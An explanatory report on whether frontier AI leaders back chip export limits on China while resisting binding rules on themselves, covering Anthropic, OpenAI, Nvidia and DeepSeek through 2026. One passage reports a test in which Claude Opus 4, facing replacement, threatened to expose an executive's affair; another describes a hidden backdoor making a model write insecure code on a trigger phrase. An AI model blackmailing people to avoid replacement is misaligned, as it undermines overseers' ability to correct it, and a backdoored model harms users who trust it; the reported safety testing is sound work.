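# Frontier AI leaders on limits for rivals and limits for themselves

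## The two kinds of limit and the question they raise

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Five of them are involved in most disputes over American AI policy: Anthropic under Dario Amodei, OpenAI under Sam Altman, Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, xAI under its founder Elon Musk, and Meta under Mark Zuckerberg. Some of these men have publicly warned that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Some have also asked the US government to limit what Chinese companies can buy, build or sell. Between 2024 and 2026, companies in this group opposed some limits on their own work and softened others. They have also asked for some. Altman urged the US Senate to adopt licensing and testing requirements in May 2023, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill with binding duties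 for frontier developers, in September 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both called for further binding rules in 2026.

Critics say frontier AI companies back limits on their rivals while resisting comparable limits on themselves, but the companies' defenders see a consistent plan. Which side is right depends on the company, the rule and the date.

### The 2023 statement and the puzzle

The best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories hold that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. Other signatories included Ilya Sutskever (then OpenAI's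 chief scientist), two co-founders of xAI, and academics at Chinese institutions, such as Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg is on the Center's list of featured signatories. The organisers remarked in their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed "but notably not Meta". A leader can only be accused of warning insincerely if he has given a warning, so the charge applies most strongly to the three chief executives who signed the statement, and much less to Zuckerberg.

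The sentence contains no policy, such as a pause or a licence, and mentions no country. But the Center added in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that the risk "will require global action", and pointed to the world's cooperation over nuclear war as the model. Nuclear arms treaties bind the states that sign them and cover those states' own arsenals.

The strongest version of the puzzle starts with the warning that an AI system that escapes human control could kill everyone. If that is true, the nationality of its builder protects nobody. The companies at the frontier are, by their own account, among the few that could build such a system soonest, and they control their own training runs but not those in China. A person who believed the warning should therefore want limits on everyone who builds the technology, and should find it easiest to start at home. Yet some of the leaders have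 sought limits on competitors while opposing or softening limits on themselves. When Amodei argued in January 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek's success made chip restrictions on China more urgent, a writer at 404 Media, in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*, asked whether restraining "our own homegrown AI companies" would "not be a good place to start". The writer had military uses of AI in mind, but the question applies with at least as much force to extinction.

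The argument has a gap because the leaders fear more than one thing. In July 2026, Amodei said his primary concern was that authoritarian governments might build stronger models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people, the Hindustan Times reported. He also listed the dangers of cyberattacks, biological attacks and alignment failures, in which models pursue aims their makers did not intend. Fear of Chinese military dominance is a reason to hold back China alone, but anyone who fears losing control of a model has reason to hold back whoever is closest to building it, which in most years has been an American company.

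### What each kind of limit involves

An export control is a government ban or licence requirement on sending goods, software or know-how to named countries or persons. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these rules for commercial technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, where it is going, what the buyer will use it for, and whether the buyer is on the Entity List, the government's register of restricted companies. Officials judge each application under a stated standard, which may be a "presumption of denial", meaning they refuse unless the exporter gives them a strong reason not to, or "case-by-case review", which has no such presumption. US rules also cover some goods that foreign factories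 make with US technology, so a chip made in Taiwan can need a US licence.

Chips are the point of control because compute, the computing power used to train and run models, is the scarcest physical ingredient of advanced AI. Only a few companies can make the specialised processors, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and these processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, which is also in short supply. Customs officers can stop a server at a port, but they can't stop a training method that a researcher has read about. But control over chips is incomplete. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, says it trained its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips alone, as the Hindustan Times noted. Smugglers also move servers through third countries. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology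 to China, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

A limit on a company's own models can be a voluntary commitment, which the company can change, or a binding rule, which is a legal duty with penalties. A binding rule on training would need a threshold, usually an amount of compute, above which the developer must notify a regulator, protect the model from theft, test it for dangerous abilities and stop training if the results cross a set line. A binding rule on deployment would require the company to pass such tests before release, report serious incidents and withdraw a model when ordered to. Either rule needs an outsider with the skill and authority to check compliance. The proposals of July 2026 covered parts of this. Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, and Hassabis asked for a standards body modeled on the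 Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate their own industry under government supervision.

The two kinds of limit burden different companies. Under an export control, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, loses sales, and Chinese developers lose compute. An American frontier developer loses little and may gain, since chips that aren't sold to China are available to American buyers. A binding rule on the developer itself takes up its staff and time, and may delay a model until after a competitor's has reached customers.

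American states can also write binding rules, but a federal law or order can displace state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. A company that asks for preemption may want one national duty in place of many different state ones, or it may want the state duties gone with nothing in their place. Whether the company names a federal duty it would accept in exchange helps show which it wants.

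### US chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

BIS announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. Exporters now needed a licence to send certain advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China, or to supply Chinese supercomputers. Applications to equip the more advanced Chinese-owned chip factories faced a presumption of denial. Officials justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation, its weapons programmes and its surveillance of its own citizens, but did not cite extinction. At a briefing on 13 October, they also tied the rules to National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's aim to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). A lead is the time by which one country is ahead of the next in capability. American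 policy thus had a rationale based on a race between countries before the extinction statement was published.

Nvidia responded with chips that fell just under the thresholds. On 17 October 2023, BIS closed this loophole by adding a limit on "performance density" (roughly, computing power per unit of chip area), as it explained in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. It also extended the licence requirement to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China or any other country under a US arms embargo.

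The Biden administration went furthest in its last days. Its "diffusion rule" of 13 January 2025 set a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes, added controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. (Weights are a model's trained parameters, and a closed model is one whose developer keeps them to itself.) The controls on weights would have bound American frontier developers directly, which shows that export controls can restrict them too. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and the head of BIS told his staff not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The formal repeal took another eighteen months.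 In the meantime, Business Standard reported, data centres in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent the computing power to Chinese companies.

Policy on individual chips changed direction more quickly. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit within the limits for China. The administration stopped its export in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped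 to US customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and eligible chips passing through the United States bore a 25 per cent tariff.

Fewer chips were delivered than licensed. From December 2025 to May 2026 the administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for Chinese companies. But Beijing wanted its industry to use domestic processors, and it let in the first H200s only in limited numbers. Most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping chips of this generation to China, after sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. She did not explain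 why or say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

In the same week BIS turned to rented computing. Its new rule, in force from 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set volume of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters now need licences for certain shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and that BIS finally repealed the diffusion rule. So at the end of 2026 the controls were tightening again, while H200 sales were still permitted but almost nobody was using the permission.

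### Three explanations

Commercial self-interest is the simplest explanation of the asymmetry, because companies like rules that weaken competitors and dislike rules that slow them down. Nvidia is an example from the opposite side of the chip dispute. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, maintains that selling to China keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and he has complained that a $50 billion market is "effectively closed to U.S. industry", as The Korea Times reported in *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He may well believe his argument, but Nvidia's commercial interest is enough to predict his position. If frontier developers behave in the same way, they should back limits on Chinese or smaller American competitors, resist limits on themselves, and change their minds when their place in the market changes. They should offer to accept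 binding rules mostly for duties they already meet. Self-interest would be a hard way to explain a company's act if it lost the company a large contract or a product launch.

On the race-based view, the safest course is for the more careful side to stay ahead and use its lead for caution. Chip controls come first because they create the time that caution will later require. A company acting on this view should press for them even when the White House prefers sales. It should judge each domestic rule by how much the rule would shorten the lead, accepting testing that takes weeks but resisting a halt that China would not share. It should also welcome limits that bind both American and Chinese developers, provided each side can check on the other. It also has to slow down at some point, because a company that finds its lead too short every year, however long the lead grows, is behaving as the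 self-interested company would.

The third explanation is feasibility, meaning that leaders back whatever can be passed at the time. Chip controls have been in place since 2022 and officials can tighten them by regulation, whereas most binding duties on American developers would need a new statute and the votes to pass it. If feasibility drives the companies, the timing of their requests should follow political openings more than changes in risk or market share. We should also expect them to say they want domestic rules well before such rules have a chance of passing, and to support them once they do. A company can cite feasibility for staying silent about a hopeless bill, but not for lobbying against one that has the votes.

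These motives can coexist in one company and often lead to the same conduct. All three would have led an American developer to support the chip controls of 2022 and 2023, so that support is weak evidence for any of them. The H200 approvals of December 2025 are better evidence because the motives no longer all favored the same response. Once the administration had decided to allow the sales, a company guided by feasibility had reason to stop arguing for controls, while one guided by the race had reason to argue harder. Self-interest gave reasons for both, because a developer benefits from weaker Chinese competitors and also from the goodwill of the government that licenses the sales.

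## The case for denying China advanced chips

Anthropic opposed the sale of H200 chips to China before the Trump administration approved it in December 2025, and Amodei attacked the decision afterwards. The company's reasons go back to 6 January 2025, when Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, asked the incoming administration for strong export controls in a Wall Street Journal article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027, and able to finish tasks that take people months or years, including designing new weapons.

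Two weeks later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek said that training V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $6 million, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent. The chip controls had been in force for more than two years and seemed to have achieved little. Amodei responded at the end of January with an essay on his personal website, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important.

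### Why cheaper models would still need more chips

Amodei begins with scaling laws, the pattern that models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training. In his illustration, each tenfold increase in spending raises the share of a set of coding tasks that a model solves by 20 percentage points, from 20 per cent at $1 million to 40 per cent at $10 million and 60 per cent at $100 million.

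Better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability. Amodei's team estimated in 2020 that improved algorithms cut the cost by a factor of 1.68 a year, and by 2025 he guessed that the factor was about 4. Amodei thinks developers will still need more chips, not fewer, because a more intelligent model is worth so much that companies put the whole saving into training one. A developer that can repeat last year's result for a quarter of the money spends at least as much as it did last year and gets a better model.

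Amodei then uses the trend to explain DeepSeek's low costs. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model as good as last year's best should cost about a quarter as much to train. V3 wasn't quite as good as the previous year's American models. He places it about twofold behind on the scaling curve, so an American developer could have matched it with half the compute. V3 would therefore be "on trend" if it cost an eighth as much as those models (1/4 × 1/2).

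This calculation slightly favors Amodei's case. He says V3 matched American models that were seven to ten months older, and over that time a fourfold annual fall in cost gives a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2. Doubling it gives 4.5 to 6.3. At DeepSeek's stated $6 million, V3 was no better than the trend if the comparable American model cost less than roughly $27 million to $38 million. Amodei has said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of that generation, cost "a few $10M's". His broader point still holds, because a cost in that range can be explained without a breakthrough, but outsiders can't confirm his stronger claim that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best".

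The $6 million also covers only part of what DeepSeek spent. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told the House science committee in written testimony that the figure left out the hundreds of experiments before the final training run. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that the major American developers had two to three times as many. DeepSeek had used a good deal of compute, so its success was poor evidence that compute no longer mattered. R1 impressed Amodei less than V3 did. R1 relied on a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for correct answers. Companies were spending so little on that stage that several could make large gains cheaply, and Amodei expected this to end as budgets grew.

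### One power or two

Amodei estimates that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expects several American companies to have the chips. If Chinese companies get them too, the world will have two AI powers, and he doubts that they would stay balanced. China could direct more talent and money to military uses and draw on a larger industrial base, so equality in AI might turn into Chinese dominance overall. If China can't get the chips, only the United States and its allies will have such systems, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

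Amodei thought China's own factories could not supply millions of competitive chips soon, so well-enforced export controls would decide which of the two worlds came about. He did not worry much about smuggling at that scale. He wrote that $1 billion of trade can be hidden, but that $10 billion would be hard to hide and a million chips might be physically difficult to move. DeepSeek's reported stock of chips seemed to support this. It included H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, and H20s, which Nvidia could still sell and Amodei wanted banned. It also included H100s, the only chips in the stock that must have been smuggled.

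He added that he did not see DeepSeek's staff as adversaries. They seemed to him "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology", but they answered to an authoritarian government. In a footnote, he said the aim was to prevent military dominance, and that people in China should share in the medical and economic benefits of AI.

Several readers found gaps in Amodei's argument. Willison (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, noted that Amodei never mentions that DeepSeek published its model's weights, which lets anyone run it. A reader on the forum LessWrong, in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected that China could steal the first very powerful models almost at once, which would prevent a one-power world. The reader conceded that China might lack the chips to run stolen models at a competitive scale, which would support part of Amodei's conclusion.

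Amodei also does not discuss loss of control, in which a model escapes its makers. He calls the controls "existentially" important, but the danger he describes is an authoritarian government with better AI than its opponents. The argument is coherent as a reason to restrict China alone, but it doesn't cover what Anthropic would do about any extinction risk from its own models.

### How the argument came to include safety

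Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, added the risk of losing control of AI to the case for chip controls. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, Clark (2025) told a House committee on 25 June that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, because models can also act in ways their creators did not intend. In his example, Anthropic researchers had given Claude Opus 4 a role at a fictional company, with access to emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major developer behaved similarly in such tests, and that America could manage this kind of risk at home but "can't manage it in China".

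He supported that contrast with Anthropic's tests of DeepSeek's models. An updated R1 refused 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. R1 was also less capable, achieving a median gain of 8.5 per cent when asked to speed up another model's training, against 200 per cent for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was testing a competitor, and its own models refused only about half the questions. Still, the results give a reason to prefer that American companies develop powerful AI first, if one accepts that someone will.

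Clark asked for milder measures at home than abroad. He wanted Congress to strengthen the chip controls and fund federal testing of AI models, but the testing agreement he described was voluntary, and he stressed that Anthropic kept "full autonomy over when and whether to release" its systems. However, he also asked for export restrictions on certain model weights, which would have affected American developers.

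Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025, shortly before the H200 decision. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) said that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and compute, and lagged meaningfully only in compute. In 2024 it had added more than ten times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States. He therefore considered advanced chips, and the machines that make them, the most important factor Washington could control. He urged the administration to keep H200-class chips off the market, and said that relaxing the controls could come to look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. He wanted America and its allies to keep "as large of a lead as possible", the phrase Jake Sullivan, Biden's National Security Advisor, had used in September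 2022. For AI developers he proposed voluntary standards.

Trump approved the sales that month. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei called the decision "crazy" and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Another remark he made at Davos is more useful for judging his sincerity. On stage with Hassabis, who expected human-level AI somewhat later, Amodei said the companies could not slow down to the longer timetable because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. Without chip sales, he said, "This is a question of competition between me and Demis", and he was confident the two of them could work that out. Both SmarterX, an AI education company, and a summary of the session by Stellar Moments quote the remark.

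Here Amodei presents chip controls as the condition for American restraint. He had not previously linked the limit on China to a limit on himself so clearly. By this reasoning, he should be willing to slow down once China lacks the chips, and others can later hold him to that. The remark does not mention Altman, Musk or Zuckerberg, whose companies would still be racing.

In May 2026 Anthropic expanded the argument into a policy paper, *2028*, which describes two scenarios for that year. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes in the controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the loopholes remain, and Chinese developers are level or only a few months behind. Anthropic warned that a close race would press companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing and would make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thought China would be more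 likely to cooperate on safety if the United States had a large lead. Yet the paper's recommendations concern chips and chipmaking equipment, Chinese access to American models, and the promotion of American AI abroad. None of them would require an American developer to test a model or delay its release.

Amodei's own cost trend provides a rough check on the figure of 12 to 24 months. If the compute needed for a given result falls fourfold a year, a developer with a quarter of its competitor's compute can repeat the competitor's best result about a year later. One with a sixteenth needs two years. Anthropic cites a study's estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, which implies a lead of 21 months. In early 2025, Amodei guessed that DeepSeek had a half to a third of an American developer's chips. By the same calculation, it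 would have been six to ten months behind, close to his estimate for V3. The calculation assumes that both sides find efficiencies equally fast. Anthropic expects the side with more compute to find them faster, which would lengthen the lead. On either assumption, chip controls only delay a Chinese system of a given power, unless the leader uses the delay to make its advantage permanent.

### How the forecasts have fared

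At the end of 2026 it was too early to judge the boldest prediction, that AI would be smarter than almost all humans. Amodei's window for this runs to the end of 2027, and Clark's narrower one, late 2026 or early 2027, was about to close. At Davos Amodei said his timeline would not turn out to be "that far off", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He acknowledged that it could take a few years, because AI can't speed up chip manufacturing or some parts of training.

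The prediction about China's access to chips has been less accurate. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, a podcast discussion of the November 2026 export rule, attributes two-fifths of China's AI compute to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In the same discussion, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that China has illicitly had millions of chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that produces Nvidia's. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip draws one to two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is between 750,000 and 1.5 million chips. At about $20,000 each, the price implied by Amodei's essay, they would have cost $15 billion to $30 billion, more than the $10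 billion he had thought would be hard to hide.

Licensed sales could have added far more. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell over 3.4 million H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, nearly four times as many as officials approved, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

Amodei's claim applied only to well-enforced controls, and these were not well enforced, so none of this refutes it. McGuire says that the Trump administration hadn't enforced the existing rules against smuggling, and that no rule on rented compute existed until November 2026. The new rule's licence-free limit is equivalent to about 200 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, far too few to train a frontier model. But McGuire warned that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies could move their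 rentals to Virginia. Amodei's assessment of the existing controls did look too optimistic by late 2026, because he had cited DeepSeek's mixed stock of chips as proof that they were "actually working and adapting".

The gap between American and Chinese models did not widen as the argument would lead one to expect. Amodei put V3 seven to ten months behind American models, and Clark put R1 about six months behind on tests relevant to national security. In January 2026 Hassabis said Chinese technology was just months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). In May Anthropic estimated the lead at "at least several months". In July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which outranked most American models, as *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) noted.

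Anthropic says Chinese developers kept up through smuggled and rented chips and through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The evidence on chips makes this plausible. But this explanation also makes the case for controls hard to test, since Anthropic could take a wide gap as proof that they work and a narrow gap as proof that they need tightening. A fairer test would be whether the gap grows while officials enforce the rules, and the rule of November 2026 may begin such a period.

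Anthropic's claims about Chinese chip production are better supported. It cites an outside analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, according to which Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, but also the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. Six months earlier, Chhabra had said that the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that American production was larger by perhaps two orders of magnitude. Together, his figures imply a ratio of about 400 to 1, while Huawei's 4 per cent implies 25 to 1. The two ratios cover different companies and dates, but Chhabra's looks imprecise, and a senator who heard his figures could have concluded that China was weaker than it is.

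### Nvidia's reply

Huang wants to keep China dependent on American technology. He also argues that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, a point he repeated to Congress in December 2026. The Korea Times reports him as saying that Chinese chipmakers sheltered from American competition would grow stronger at home and then compete abroad. He accepts that national security requires some limits.

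Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "we cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips". He argued that China would develop its own industry whatever America sold, and that sales would only help it in the meantime. Anthropic added in the 2028 paper that Beijing had launched its main programmes for the chip industry years before the controls. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports support him on this point, because a government that restricts a better foreign chip to protect its own manufacturers does not intend to become dependent. But the restrictions also weaken his warning about sales, since chips that Beijing keeps out do not help China.

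Anthropic also cites the fall in Huawei's expected share, from 4 to 2 per cent, as evidence that controls have not set off a successful Chinese drive to catch up. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Huawei's output could grow quickly and still shrink as a share of Nvidia's if Nvidia's grew faster. Testing Huang's claim would require knowing how much Huawei would have produced if Nvidia had kept selling freely, which nobody can observe.

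Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) raises a separate objection, that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI because engineers who are short of chips learn to write software that uses them more efficiently. Amodei replied that DeepSeek had not been much shorter of chips than American companies, so scarcity was not the main cause of its innovations. Anthropic later answered that finding efficient methods itself takes compute, because researchers have to run many experiments. Chinese executives have also complained that a shortage of chips holds them back, which they would have little reason to say if scarcity were helping them.

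Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended the controls on narrower grounds. Fortune (2025) reported that she had "mixed feelings" about them and thought it an open question whether they had been wise. But she argued that the United States had already alerted China to the importance of chips and given manufacturers around the world a reason to avoid American components, and that reversing course would not undo this harm. Her argument supports keeping the controls without relying on Amodei's picture of a one-power world.

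Nvidia made some concessions in late 2026, as Congress prepared to question Huang about how restricted chips had reached China. The company said it would require some overseas data centres to use a tool that verifies where their chips are, and it backed legislation to give the new rules on remote access a firmer legal basis, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

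### What the position cost Anthropic, and what it earned

Anthropic quarrelled with Nvidia, an important supplier, over chip controls. In May 2025 Nvidia criticised it for raising concerns about Chinese smuggling tactics, according to The American Bazaar. Nvidia and Microsoft still announced plans in November to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic between them, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026). Amodei made his North Korea comparison two months later, and Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that he was attacking the conduct of a major investor. This took some nerve, but the risk was limited because Nvidia profits from Anthropic's growth and Anthropic can also use Google's and Amazon's chips.

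Anthropic's decision to cut off Chinese-owned customers is better evidence of sincerity. It already barred users in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities headquartered in China. Chhabra told the Senate that Chinese firms had been getting access through subsidiaries in third countries, and that Chinese law could compel them to share data with the state. He said that Anthropic was the only frontier developer with such a rule and that it had put national security ahead of its "near-term profit interest". He gave no figure for the lost revenue, so it's hard to say how large the sacrifice was, but no law required Anthropic to give up these customers, and its American competitors could still serve them.

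Chhabra then asked Congress and the administration to consider similar restrictions on the whole sector. A wish to make the policy more effective could explain the request, because a Chinese subsidiary that loses Claude can switch to another American model. Commercial interest could also explain it, because sector-wide restrictions would have removed the disadvantage that Anthropic had taken on.

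The clearest benefit of chip controls to Anthropic is that they handicap its Chinese competitors, which often charge less and give away their weights. Amodei denied in the essay that controls were "a way to duck the competition", and said that American companies would still have to build better models. In July 2026 critics accused Anthropic of lobbying against open-weight models. *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amodei denied this and again named chip sales to China as what he opposed. He held the same position when the Biden administration was tightening the controls and when Trump was loosening them, and in January 2026 he criticised the government and an investor at once, which is some evidence of sincerity. A company guided only by what was feasible would have dropped the issue after December 2025. Self-interest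 remains a possible explanation, because the handicap to Chinese competitors might be worth more to Anthropic than the goodwill it lost.

### OpenAI's doubts about chip controls

Altman did not share Amodei's confidence in chip controls. When asked at a briefing for reporters in San Francisco in August 2025 whether it would be reassuring if fewer advanced chips were reaching China, he replied, "My instinct is that doesn't work", according to Newsio's *OpenAI's Altman warns the U.S. is underestimating China's next-gen AI threat* (2025), which reproduces CNBC's report. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that export controls alone won't hold back* also quotes this reply and counts him as the second head of a major technology company to question whether the controls were effective.

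Altman doubted whether the policy could succeed, but he did not call for its repeal. He told the reporters that he was worried about China, which could probably build capacity for running models faster than the United States. He thought the contest had too many layers to say simply who was ahead. In February 2026 he called the progress of Chinese technology companies "remarkable" and in some areas "near the frontier", as eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China's AI Rise 'Remarkable'* (2026) reported.

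In May 2025, Altman urged senators to avoid regulations that could "slow down" the United States in its race with China, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*. He was arguing against restrictions on American companies, while Amodei cited the same race to justify restrictions on Chinese ones. Altman was sceptical of chip controls, so any evidence that OpenAI wanted stricter limits for rivals than for itself would have to come from its other requests to Washington.

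## OpenAI's March 2025 requests to the White House

OpenAI sent the White House a fifteen-page letter on 13 March 2025. President Trump had ordered his officials to write an AI Action Plan by July, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had invited proposals. The office later published more than 10,000 comments, according to the White House (2025). Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed the letter and asked for limits on Chinese chips, models and companies, and for fewer limits on American developers.

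| Limits on China | Relief for American developers |
|---|---|
| Keep strict controls on chip sales, and perhaps extend them to chips for running models and for reinforcement learning | Remove caps on the compute that allied countries can buy |
| Bar China and a few aligned countries from American AI systems | Keep any export controls on model weights light enough for American models to spread |
| Coordinate worldwide bans on Huawei chips and other Chinese AI infrastructure | Protect training on copyrighted material as fair use |
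| Consider barring Chinese equipment and models from data centres in allied countries | Give companies that volunteer for federal testing protection from liability and from state rules on frontier model security |
| Test foreign models for back doors | Leave American companies free to decide whether to take part in testing |

Lehane also wanted tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees for data centres, and faster approval of AI tools for federal agencies.

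Lehane's request for a ban on Chinese models was fairly narrow. The diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers, and OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but admit more countries to the first. Lehane listed the ban among the security requirements that "could" apply to data centres in first-tier countries, and he did not ask for a general ban on DeepSeek in the United States. He also left unclear whether the ban would cover every Chinese model or only those "that violate user privacy".

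The proposed ban on Huawei chips was broader, and Lehane gave a commercial reason for it. He listed it among steps to expand American companies' market share, separately from the security requirements. Officials may have good security reasons to keep Huawei out of allied data centres, but here OpenAI was asking them to remove a competitor to American products.

### DeepSeek's service and its downloaded weights

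Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", but gave no evidence about its funding or ownership. His security argument depends mainly on what Chinese law could make the company do. He warned that DeepSeek must hand over user data when the state demands it. This is a real concern for people who use DeepSeek's app, because their questions go to the company's servers. But DeepSeek also publishes its weights, so a hospital can run the model on its own isolated machines without sending DeepSeek any data.

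Lehane's second warning was that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, a risk he compared with that of Huawei. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #11*, replied that DeepSeek can't do this to an open model and called the comparison "disingenuous at best". He is right about copies that people have already downloaded, but DeepSeek could train a hidden flaw into a model before publishing it, such as a tendency to write insecure code when a certain phrase appears. A user who inspected the model's billions of weights might never find the flaw. Lehane also proposed that federal officials test foreign models for back doors, which would address this danger more directly than a ban, provided the tests can find such flaws.

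Lehane also wrote that DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain how to commit identity fraud or steal intellectual property. Downloaded models have this problem too, and it may be worse there because DeepSeek can't correct a copy on someone else's computer. But banning Chinese models from allied data centres would not stop a criminal from running one elsewhere. American open-weight models can pose the same problem, and Lehane did not propose restricting them. He wrote that America needed both open and closed models, and OpenAI signed an industry letter on open-weight models in July 2026.

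### Relief from state law

Lehane proposed that the Commerce Department run a single "front door" for AI companies, perhaps by remaking the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested frontier models. Companies would work with it "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from liability and from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane cited SB 1047 as an example of such a rule. OpenAI had opposed the California bill, and the governor had vetoed it in 2024.

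The letter sets no threshold above which developers must submit models for testing, and it does not require them to delay models that fail. Lehane proposed that AI companies provide compute to public universities, and his security requirements for data centres abroad would have applied to American operators too. Neither obligation would have affected a decision to train or release a model. He acknowledged that frontier models could worsen cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, but did not mention extinction or loss of control, although Altman had signed the extinction statement less than two years earlier.

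Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a libertarian research centre, said the preemption proposal "confuses me a little bit". OpenAI had not named a national framework to replace the state rules. Lehane defended the exchange in a Bloomberg interview republished by Insurance Journal (2025). He said that the AI Safety Institute could be the main point of contact between government and industry, and that companies that let it review their models could receive liability protection.

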